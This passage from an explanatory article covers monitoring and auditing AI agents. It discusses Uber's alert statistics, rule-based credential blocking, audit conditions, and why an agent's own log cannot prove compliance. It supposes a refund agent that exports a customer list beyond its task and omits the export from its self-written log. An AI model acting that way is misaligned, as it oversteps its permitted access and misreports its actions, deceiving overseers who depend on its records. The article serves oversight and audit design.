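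Uber has used the system for more than ten months, and it processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34 percent were real problems, 17 percent came from harmless activity such as the company's own security tests, and 49 percent were false. Many of the false alarms involved long sessions with large amounts of code. These figures show that people can work with such a system, but they don't measure how many problems it missed.

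A simple rule may be better than a model when a company can state exactly what it wants to prevent. Uber blocks prompts that contain passwords or other credentials by looking for typical patterns, and 206 of the 212 credentials it detected were real. The shop could refuse any call in a refund task that returns more than one customer's address. This rule would stop the export without anyone judging its purpose.

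### What a later auditor needs

A checker's verdict may be wrong, or someone may question an action months later. An auditor then has to judge the action from the records. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for making that judgment, each corresponding to a question the auditor must answer.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the shop needs for the export |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The call's arguments and the number of addresses returned |
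| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any refusals, retries and approvals around the call |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The rule in force and every field the rule uses |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the manager to the agent and the address tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes, ideally a signature that outsiders can verify |

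A gap in any row can prevent the auditor from reaching a verdict. If the log omits the calls' arguments, for example, the auditor cannot check whether a refund agent read only the address of the customer named in its task.

Conseca uses a different policy for each task, so the shop also has to keep the policy, along with the request and the trusted context behind it. If the shop keeps only the request and runs the model again a year later, the model might write different rules, and the auditor would be judging the agent by a policy that never applied to it. With Task Shield or AlignmentCheck, the shop should keep the verdict and the version of the model that produced it.

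A company will probably make claims about many actions at once, such as "in March, our refund agent read only the records of customers named in its tasks". Zhao argues that an auditor can check such a claim only if the company first specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the question is undecidable.

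The agent's own log is never enough to support the claim. If the log shows three permitted reads in March, it would look the same whether those were the agent's only actions or the agent also exported the customer list and left that out. Any method that used only the log would have to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the log would not help, just as the hash chain did not expose the replies missing from Dai and colleagues' records.

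The auditor therefore needs a second record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. This mismatch does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. The shop could avoid that doubt by giving its refund agent a separate account and having the customer database log every read.

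Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One export in the database's log would disprove the claim about March. To support it, the auditor would need to know that every read passed through the database and matched a task.

Matching an action in the database's log to the manager's instruction requires a link between the two logs, such as the field for context or intent that Li and colleagues suggest adding to the Model Context Protocol. If that field held a task number, a reviewer could trace an entry in the database's log back to the manager's instruction.

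Some claims cannot be checked even with both records. Zhao notes that log fields cannot show whether an agent followed a rule about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information". "Every action served its task" is a rule of the same kind, so the shop would need a person or a checking model to judge it. The narrower claim about which customers' records the agent read needs no such judgement. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the rule requires. For this claim, the database could log the agent's account, the task number and the customer numbers, without copying any addresses.
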